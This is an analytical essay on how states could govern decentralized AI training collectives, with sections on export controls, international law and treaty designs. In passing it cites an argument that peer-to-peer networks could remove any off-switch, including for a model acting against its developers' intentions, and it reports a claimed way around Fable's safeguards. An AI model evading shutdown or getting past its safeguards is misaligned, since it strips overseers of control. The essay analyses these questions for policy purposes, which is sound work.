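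Action against code can be uncertain. GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code after OFAC sanctioned the mixer, then restored it after OFAC explained in September 2022 that Americans could still copy and publish it. An American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so a government that wanted training software removed would have to justify the restriction on speech.

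### Eight B200s and the home computer

People who hear about decentralized training tend to imagine thousands of small data centers, or individual consumers, pooling their spare computing, as Epoch AI observes. The idea of individual consumers fits Covenant-72B badly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records:

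$$(72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times 16 \approx 1.16 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

That is about 1,160 gigabytes. Eight B200s hold about 1,440 gigabytes, while one of the best gaming cards holds 32. Lidin and colleagues used eight B200s and still had to move some data off the GPUs and back in each round, because the optimizer's records and the store of unsent changes are needed at different times. Nvidia rates its eight-B200 machine at about 14 kilowatts, roughly eight times what an ordinary American household circuit can supply.

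Most of these machines were therefore probably in data centers, whose owners keep invoices and respond to subpoenas. An investigator could use those records to identify contributors who appear on the blockchain only as account numbers. This would be less useful for Pluralis-8B, because many of its machines could have been in people's homes. But Pluralis controlled that run closely enough that an authority could have stopped it without finding any contributors.

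### After publication

Once the weights are public, an order to the coordinator can stop later versions, official support and further publicity, but it can't affect copies on other people's machines. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled has the same limit.

A model is easier to withdraw while its developer holds the only copies than after its weights are public. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had built from its users' pictures. Deletion was practical because the company held the models itself. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone soon posted them publicly. Meta, a wealthy company that had never meant to publish the weights, sent removal notices to sites that carried them, but copies kept circulating. Covenant AI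 published its weights deliberately, so withdrawing them would probably be at least as hard.

Hosts can still make a model harder to find. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a researcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board. It did so without a court order. The block was worthwhile even though others already had the file, because far more people will use a model they can download with one click than will search for a copy.

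Authorities also keep their powers over businesses that run the model for customers. A company that offers a chatbot built on Covenant-72B has a bank account, advertising and servers, and a regulator can order it to stop if the service breaks the law.

### The "no off-switch" argument

Kryś and colleagues think governments should keep the option of shutting down both the training and the use of a powerful model, in case people misuse it or it acts against its developers' intentions. Open weights make this harder, but Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model doesn't by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because serving many users takes specialized chips that usually sit in data centers and cost more than most people can afford. An authority that wants to stop large-scale use can therefore go to the owners of those chips.

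A true peer-to-peer network might remove that option too. Its machines would start and coordinate tasks themselves, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and bring a replacement up to date when one failed, so switching off any single machine would change very little. Kryś and colleagues think that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would make the problem worse. They cite Long's essay as evidence that people in decentralized AI have recognized the problem but have no clear solution.

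The argument depends on fully peer-to-peer coordination, which Kryś and colleagues had not found in any training protocol by 2025. Covenant-72B was not fully peer-to-peer either, since it needed a validator and a storage company. The argument also depends on enough suitable hardware being beyond any one government's reach. Kryś and colleagues note that the most advanced chips can be too expensive for most developers, partly because fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost.

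Scarce hardware is a better answer for training than for use. Running Covenant-72B takes much less memory than training it:

$$(72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times 2 \approx 145 \text{ gigabytes}$$

at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and about 36 gigabytes if someone shortens each parameter to 4 bits, which a well-equipped personal computer can hold. A fraud ring that wanted to converse with a million victims would still need a lot of hardware, and its supplier could cut it off. A person who wanted one set of dangerous instructions would not. For a model about as capable as Meta's best open model of 2023 this may not matter much, but for a far more capable one it could decide whether regulators can afford to wait until after release.

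### Mueller's objection to governing compute

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that hardware is an unusually convenient means of controlling AI because computing power is detectable, since advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips; excludable, since physical chips can be withheld; and quantifiable, since chips and their use can be measured. GovAI also cautions that being able to use compute this way doesn't mean that governments should.

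Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that what people call AI is a collection of computing applications within a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate thing to govern. Governing it would therefore mean governing nearly all of computing, including chip production, cloud companies, the internet and software distribution. He thinks such controls would threaten free expression, competition and innovation, and he doubts they would work where states compete for power and "no single state has supreme authority over the entire ecosystem". In his view, current proposals tend to be unfeasible, to require an extraordinary concentration of power, or both.

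The collectives are evidence for part of Mueller's case. Covenant-72B's training run used about 160 GPUs at a time, so the claim that training is conspicuous because it needs tens of thousands of chips doesn't hold at this scale. Removing the model from circulation would also require the broad control over storage, software and personal computers that Mueller warns about.

His argument is less persuasive against a narrow order, such as a court telling one operator to switch off one validator. A court can do that under ordinary law without governing all of computing. His point about competing states still applies if the operator lives somewhere that won't enforce the order.

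### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government directive can quickly take a model offline when one company controls it, as happened in the United States in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive, which was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

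*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a way around Fable's safeguards could make the model work as a cyberweapon. Sacks said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

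The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for certain exports. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns interim controls on emerging technology.

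It is doubtful that these provisions justified the order. The letter covered all foreign nationals, far more people than the rule on military intelligence covers. It also treated using a model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review points out that this conflicts with the department's usual treatment of cloud computing and with its earlier statement that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raised similar objections.

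The dispute between the company and the government ended quickly. On June 26 Anthropic said it could offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, and on June 30 it said the department had lifted the controls and access would start returning the next day (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites Reuters (*США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic*, 2026).

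### Sending the same letter to a collective

During a run, an authority could send a letter like this to the coordinator. Prime Intellect and Nous Research are American companies with known addresses. Covenant AI's home country is unconfirmed, so the department might have had to show that its rules covered the model.

The legal theory would fit a run like Covenant-72B better than it fitted Anthropic. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest subject for export controls because they are the technology itself. Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers when customers used a model, whereas Covenant AI's peers all held complete copies. If the coordinator was American and a peer was abroad, each round involved something much closer to an ordinary export. The exemption for published software might still protect a coordinator that released intermediate versions.

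A coordinator could comply much as Anthropic did. It probably wouldn't know its peers' nationalities, so the safe course would be to shut them all out, which would end the run. Unlike Anthropic's customers, who had no copy of the model, the peers would keep the last version they had downloaded.

After a model's release, nobody could carry out most of the order. The department could write to the coordinator, but the coordinator can't disable anyone's copy or tell whether a user is a foreign national. The coordinator could test for security risks and cooperate on its next model, as Anthropic promised to, but it would learn of malicious use only if somebody reported it. A letter to Hugging Face could interrupt downloads, but Hugging Face would have good grounds to contest it under the exemption for published software.

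Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a related criticism of the order itself, that an export control works only on something in one place and can otherwise only add friction and delay. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Lawfare treats the release as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so only the timing and the advertising can have been a response. Still, a customer who lost access to Fable that weekend could download a replacement, possibly a less capable one, that the Commerce Department could not switch off by sending a letter.

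## Whether a state can make commitments for a collective

A state can make commitments about the parts of a collective within its jurisdiction, but not for the collective as a whole. The United States, for example, could promise other governments that its own agencies will stay out of decentralized training runs, and that it will regulate American companies, American citizens and anyone who owns GPUs on American soil. It could not honestly promise that nobody anywhere will train a particular kind of model, because some of the people who might do so live where American police and courts have no power.

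A state can guarantee a worldwide result only in the sense of agreeing to pay if that result isn't achieved. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. Governments could accept similar liability for models that their companies train. This would compensate victims but would not prevent the harm. If a training run had contributors in ten countries, their governments would first have to agree on how to divide the cost.

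### Which states have jurisdiction over a run

A state's jurisdiction covers the power to make law for people and events sufficiently connected to it, and the power to enforce that law by arresting people, searching buildings and seizing property. International law lets a state legislate for conduct on its territory, for its nationals wherever they are and, more controversially, for acts abroad that have substantial effects at home. A state can normally enforce its law only within its borders.

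The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with both powers in the *Lotus* case (1927). A French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when the steamer reached Constantinople. The judges split equally, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but the limit on enforcement abroad still applies.

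Suppose an American company coordinates a training run and a Swiss foundation holds the keys to the network. One validator operates in Germany and another in Singapore, and the peers are in ten countries, including those two and the United States.

| State | Connection to the run | What it could do without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The coordinator is an American company, and some peers are on American soil | Order the company to stop, and forbid Americans anywhere to take part |
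| Switzerland | The foundation exists under Swiss law | Order the foundation's directors to use the keys or give them up |
| Germany and Singapore | Each has a validator and some peers | Shut down or search those machines |
| The seven other countries | Each has some peers | Regulate those machines and their owners |
| A country where the finished model does harm | The effects | Apply its own law, but arrest or seize only what comes within its borders |

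Eleven states have a connection to this run before the model has harmed anyone, so it falls under some national jurisdiction, but no single state can control all of it. Suppose the United States and Switzerland agree to stop their people from training models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and Singapore does not join. The American company would have to withdraw, the Swiss foundation could not help, and peers in the United States would have to leave. But the validator in Singapore could continue with peers from the other countries if someone took over the coordinator's work. An American engineer who moved to Singapore to do that work would still be breaking American law, but American police could not arrest the engineer there. Singapore would probably refuse extradition, since states generally extradite only for acts that both countries treat as crimes.

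The United States has another means of control because it claims authority over American-designed chips after they leave the country. It recently extended this approach to remote use of chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the Commerce Department issued rules on November 16 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the restrictions include chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. This narrows what had been the largest gap in American export controls. It is less clear whether lending a GPU to a permissionless run gives the coordinator "remote access"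 under the new rules.

### When a private run becomes a state's responsibility

States are not normally responsible for what private people do. The main exceptions are in articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding customary law.

Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for all their abuses, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a government would not be responsible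 for a collective's model just because it gave the collective cheap GPUs, but it probably would be if it told the coordinator what to train and when to release it. If a peer is itself a government laboratory, its contribution is the state's own conduct.

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of a state if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough, so a minister's congratulations to the developers of Covenant-72B would not make the minister's country responsible for the model.

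The court also found that Iran had broken its obligations before its leaders endorsed anything, because it had failed to protect the embassy. Under this duty of due diligence, a state is responsible for failing to take reasonable steps, not for the private act itself. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy, and Britain let it sail. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other such ships. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice described a state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states.

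A 2011 opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber on deep-sea mining shows how far such a duty goes. A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and that state must ensure that the company follows the rules. The Chamber explained that "ensure" means the state must make its best efforts, with adequate laws and supervision, but need not guarantee that the company will comply. If the state has met this duty and the company can't pay for the damage, the victim may get nothing.

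Due diligence would have required little of any state during the Covenant-72B run. Training a general-purpose model doesn't by itself violate another country's rights, and a government can't act on a peer that it has no reason to know about. That would change if one government gave another good evidence that a validator on its territory was helping to train a model for attacking hospitals. Even then, the two might disagree about whether the law required action. In 2015 a UN group of experts included a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations, and governments still dispute whether this is a binding duty.

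### Treaty designs for private actors

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes further than due diligence. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. In 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission, partly because the satellites would be hard to track. The commission made the company pay $900,000. The supervising state could therefore act even though the launch took place abroad, but it did so only after the launch.

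Applied to training, this design would require a coordinator to get a license before a large run and make one government responsible to the others for the coordinator's behavior. But a rocket launch is visible and needs a launch site, while the machines in a training run look like any other rented computers. The treaty also leaves supervision to the "appropriate" state without saying which state that is, so eleven states involved in a run might each name another. A related treaty on registering space objects requires states that took part in the same launch to agree on which of them will register the object. States could adopt a similar rule for training runs, with the coordinator's home country as the default.

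Licensing works only in the countries that join. The UN Security Council avoided this problem in Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires all UN members, whatever treaties they have signed, to pass and enforce laws against private groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would bind Singapore in the example above and leave a collective with far fewer places to move.

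However, governments already agreed that private groups should not have the weapons covered by Resolution 1540, while training a language model is lawful nearly everywhere. To pass a similar resolution on AI, the UN Security Council would first need to define which models or training runs are forbidden, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto the definition. States have also implemented Resolution 1540 unevenly, and the committee that reviews their reports cannot punish them. The resolution is already somewhat relevant to open models, because someone who used Covenant-72B to help build a biological weapon would break the kind of law it requires states to have.

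The law of the sea covers ships for which no state takes responsibility. Every ship is supposed to have a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies must control it. A warship of any country may board a ship that it reasonably suspects has no nationality. A ship that switches between flags for convenience can't rely on any of them, and other states may treat it as having no nationality. This last rule could be adapted for a collective that claims to be American, Swiss or stateless depending on which is convenient.

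The comparison with stateless ships fails because almost every GPU is in some country's territory. Any warship can board a stateless ship on the high seas because those waters belong to nobody. If another state disabled a machine in Singapore without permission, it would violate Singapore's sovereignty, even if the collective had no legal form. A registration system could also go wrong as it has at sea, where many shipowners register their vessels in countries with which they have little connection. A coordinator could choose a lenient home state in the same way.

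### What the United States and China have agreed

The 2026 talks between the United States and China have included promises about a state's own conduct, about people under its jurisdiction, and about a worldwide result. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Taken literally, this is a promise neither government can keep, because people can already download capable open models, including Chinese ones. It could also mean, more modestly, that each government will make its own companies guard their unpublished weights.

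In September the presidents agreed to something narrower: a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two agreements but calls the subject AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent has since said the countries also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

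An AI incident channel between governments depends on what each government can find out from its own companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in the other country.

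Such rules could easily miss a collective. If an agent running on Covenant-72B broke into a Chinese website, neither Covenant AI nor any major company would necessarily know. Whoever ran the agent might have good reason to keep quiet, so the American government could report the incident only if a victim or an investigator told it. The subject may still come up in the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic. China also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, which might make a measure like Resolution 1540 easier to discuss there.

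The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The promise covers the two governments' own conduct, which they have the power to control, and doesn't apply to private collectives. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

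Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what these would contain or when the countries would negotiate them. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on detailed rules for private training runs.

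### A rule for clusters above 16 H100s

Published treaty proposals are much more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes defining a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. If owners had been required to register every such cluster, a single contributor to Covenant-72B would probably have had to register.

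The proposal rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's ratings for the B200 are about 2,250 to 2,500 trillion, depending on the version, so at the lower figure eight of them are equivalent to

$$\frac{8 \times 2{,}250}{989} \approx 18.2 \text{ H100s}$$

and at the higher figure to 20.2. The eight also hold about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, more than the limit of 1,280.

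Seven B200s at the lower rating fall just below both limits. They reach 15,750 trillion operations per second, against a limit of 15,824, and hold about 1,260 gigabytes. A contributor could therefore avoid the rule by removing one GPU, though training a model as large as Covenant-72B on the other seven would be slower and might require software changes.

The draft definition partly addresses this. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition fits decentralized runs well. Under it, Covenant-72B's 20 accepted peers would count as a single cluster of about 360 H100-equivalents, and INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s would also be covered, although each of its peers had only eight. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the condition could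 cover them too, since 41 cards with 32 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit.

A single machine is easy to register because it has an owner and an address, but a cluster spread over ten countries needs a rule about who registers it and where. The coordinator is the best choice because it knows the total size of the run, while each peer knows only its own hardware. In a permissionless run, however, the total changes whenever someone joins or leaves, so the coordinator would have to register an upper limit or keep updating the entry.

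The proposal would also have an international authority monitor training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which could use only approved techniques. Covenant-72B used 48 times that amount, INTELLECT-1 six times and Pluralis-8B about three times. A treaty with this threshold would therefore cover the main decentralized runs at their current size, well below the frontier.

Private owners in countries outside the treaty would have no duty to register. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories use export controls to limit those countries' access to advanced hardware, while offering members technical help. This would pressure governments to join and make new peers harder to assemble, but it would not affect GPUs already in those countries. The paper also proposes that "custodians" report their AI computation to their home government and an international agency. If the custodian is whoever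 holds the hardware, each contributor could report accurately, but the reports would not show that the computation belonged to a single run unless they also identified the run.

Verification is a weak point in most of these proposals. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organization RAND that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate runs of $10^{22}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B's compute would divide into 48 runs of that size. Inspectors looking for unusual electricity use would find it hard to distinguish one machine with eight B200s from other equipment in a data center. Running at its rated 14 kilowatts, the machine uses about 336 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 3,600 for BLOOM's training.

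A chip that counted its own operations would make hidden runs easier to detect, because inspectors would not have to trust the owner's figures. Ansari reports estimates that such meters need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough, so they are unlikely to support a treaty before the early 2030s. Many existing chips would have no meter. Some proposals would also let governments disable chips remotely, but countries that import chips have good reason to refuse, because the few countries that make chips would hold most of that power.

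### Whether a collective could make its own promise

If no state can commit a whole collective, the collective might make the commitment itself. Some armed groups have done this. They can't join the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines because only states can, so Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organization founded in 2000, invites them to sign a "deed of commitment" instead. A group's leaders promise to stop using such mines, order their commanders to obey, and accept monitoring. Geneva Call and the Canton of Geneva also sign, and the canton keeps the document. Dozens of groups have signed the deed on mines. Signing gives them no new legal status, which makes the deed easier for governments to tolerate.

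Unlike the other designs, a deed like this would provide a direct promise from the people doing the training. It works for armed groups because their leaders can give orders and punish people who disobey. Covenant AI could have signed for itself and its employees, but it had no such authority over the contributors, who could leave at any time, though it could refuse their work. If the validator's operator had also signed, the two together could have kept a promise about Covenant-72B without any contributor's consent.

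Suppose the collective had promised to stop its run before $10^{25}$ FLOP. A model of this size would reach that limit after about 1.9 million accepted updates. Software could stop the run automatically before then, and an outside monitor with access to the validator's lists could count the updates as they arrived. The monitor would also have to check that nobody was using the same updates in a second run with another validator. This promise would be easier to verify than those many governments could make about their own companies, because the validator already keeps the necessary records.

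Signatures from Bittensor's foundations would add less. The holders of the upgrade keys could promise to pause payments to a run that broke the deed, but someone would first have to tell them about the breach. Token holders have no vote on the network's rules and could not authorize anybody to sign for them. A registered association like those Wyoming offers could sign, but it would bind its members only as far as they had agreed to its rules.

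Forks are a greater problem. A fork is a separate version of a project, developed from a copy of its code, and the Apache license lets anyone start one from Covenant-72B's published weights. The people behind a fork would not have signed any commitment. In 2016, after a thief took about $60 million in cryptocurrency from a project on the Ethereum blockchain, most participants adopted a changed version that reversed the theft. Their decision did not bind the minority who objected. The minority kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

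A coordinator's commitment also may not bind its successor. A deed signed by Covenant AI in March 2026, for example, would not have bound the team that took over its subnet in April. The deed could have required Covenant AI to obtain the same promise from any successor, but Covenant AI left during a dispute and might not have been able to obtain it. A license that made every later user accept the same limit might cover some forks, but enforcing it would depend on someone being willing to sue, and courts have not settled how far copyright protects model weights.

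A commitment may still be worth having even if it does not bind forks. A fork gets the code and the weights, but it has to find its own validator, GPUs and money. The suppliers of these could agree to deal only with projects that had signed the commitment. Geneva Call has a similar problem with armed splinter groups, which may reject what their former leaders signed.

### Whether the gap matters at present scale

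People who see little reason for concern can point out that these runs are small and that a known organization is behind each well-documented one. Kryś and colleagues see a possible benefit for relations between states, since countries could train a model together while each keeps its data at home. A treaty that made such projects very difficult would have a real drawback, and negotiators with limited time would do better to concentrate on the few companies at the frontier.

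The opposing argument is mainly about timing. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the meters that could verify one may take another five and a half to eight years. Even at the slower of the growth rates considered earlier, collectives could pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold by early 2028. A gap that is harmless when negotiations begin might therefore be serious before the treaty takes effect. Fair Observer goes further, predicting that decentralized AI will grow beyond what either the United States or China can provide. The hardware evidence does not support that prediction, but a collective could break a treaty limit without overtaking either country.

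Which argument is stronger depends on where a treaty sets its limits. A treaty covering runs near the frontier, at $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, loses almost nothing today by leaving collectives out. But several collectives have already trained above $10^{22}$ FLOP, so a treaty that starts there would fail in its first year if it ignored them. It would have to explicitly impose duties on coordinators and validators, and include enough countries that a collective could not move its validator to a country that had not signed.
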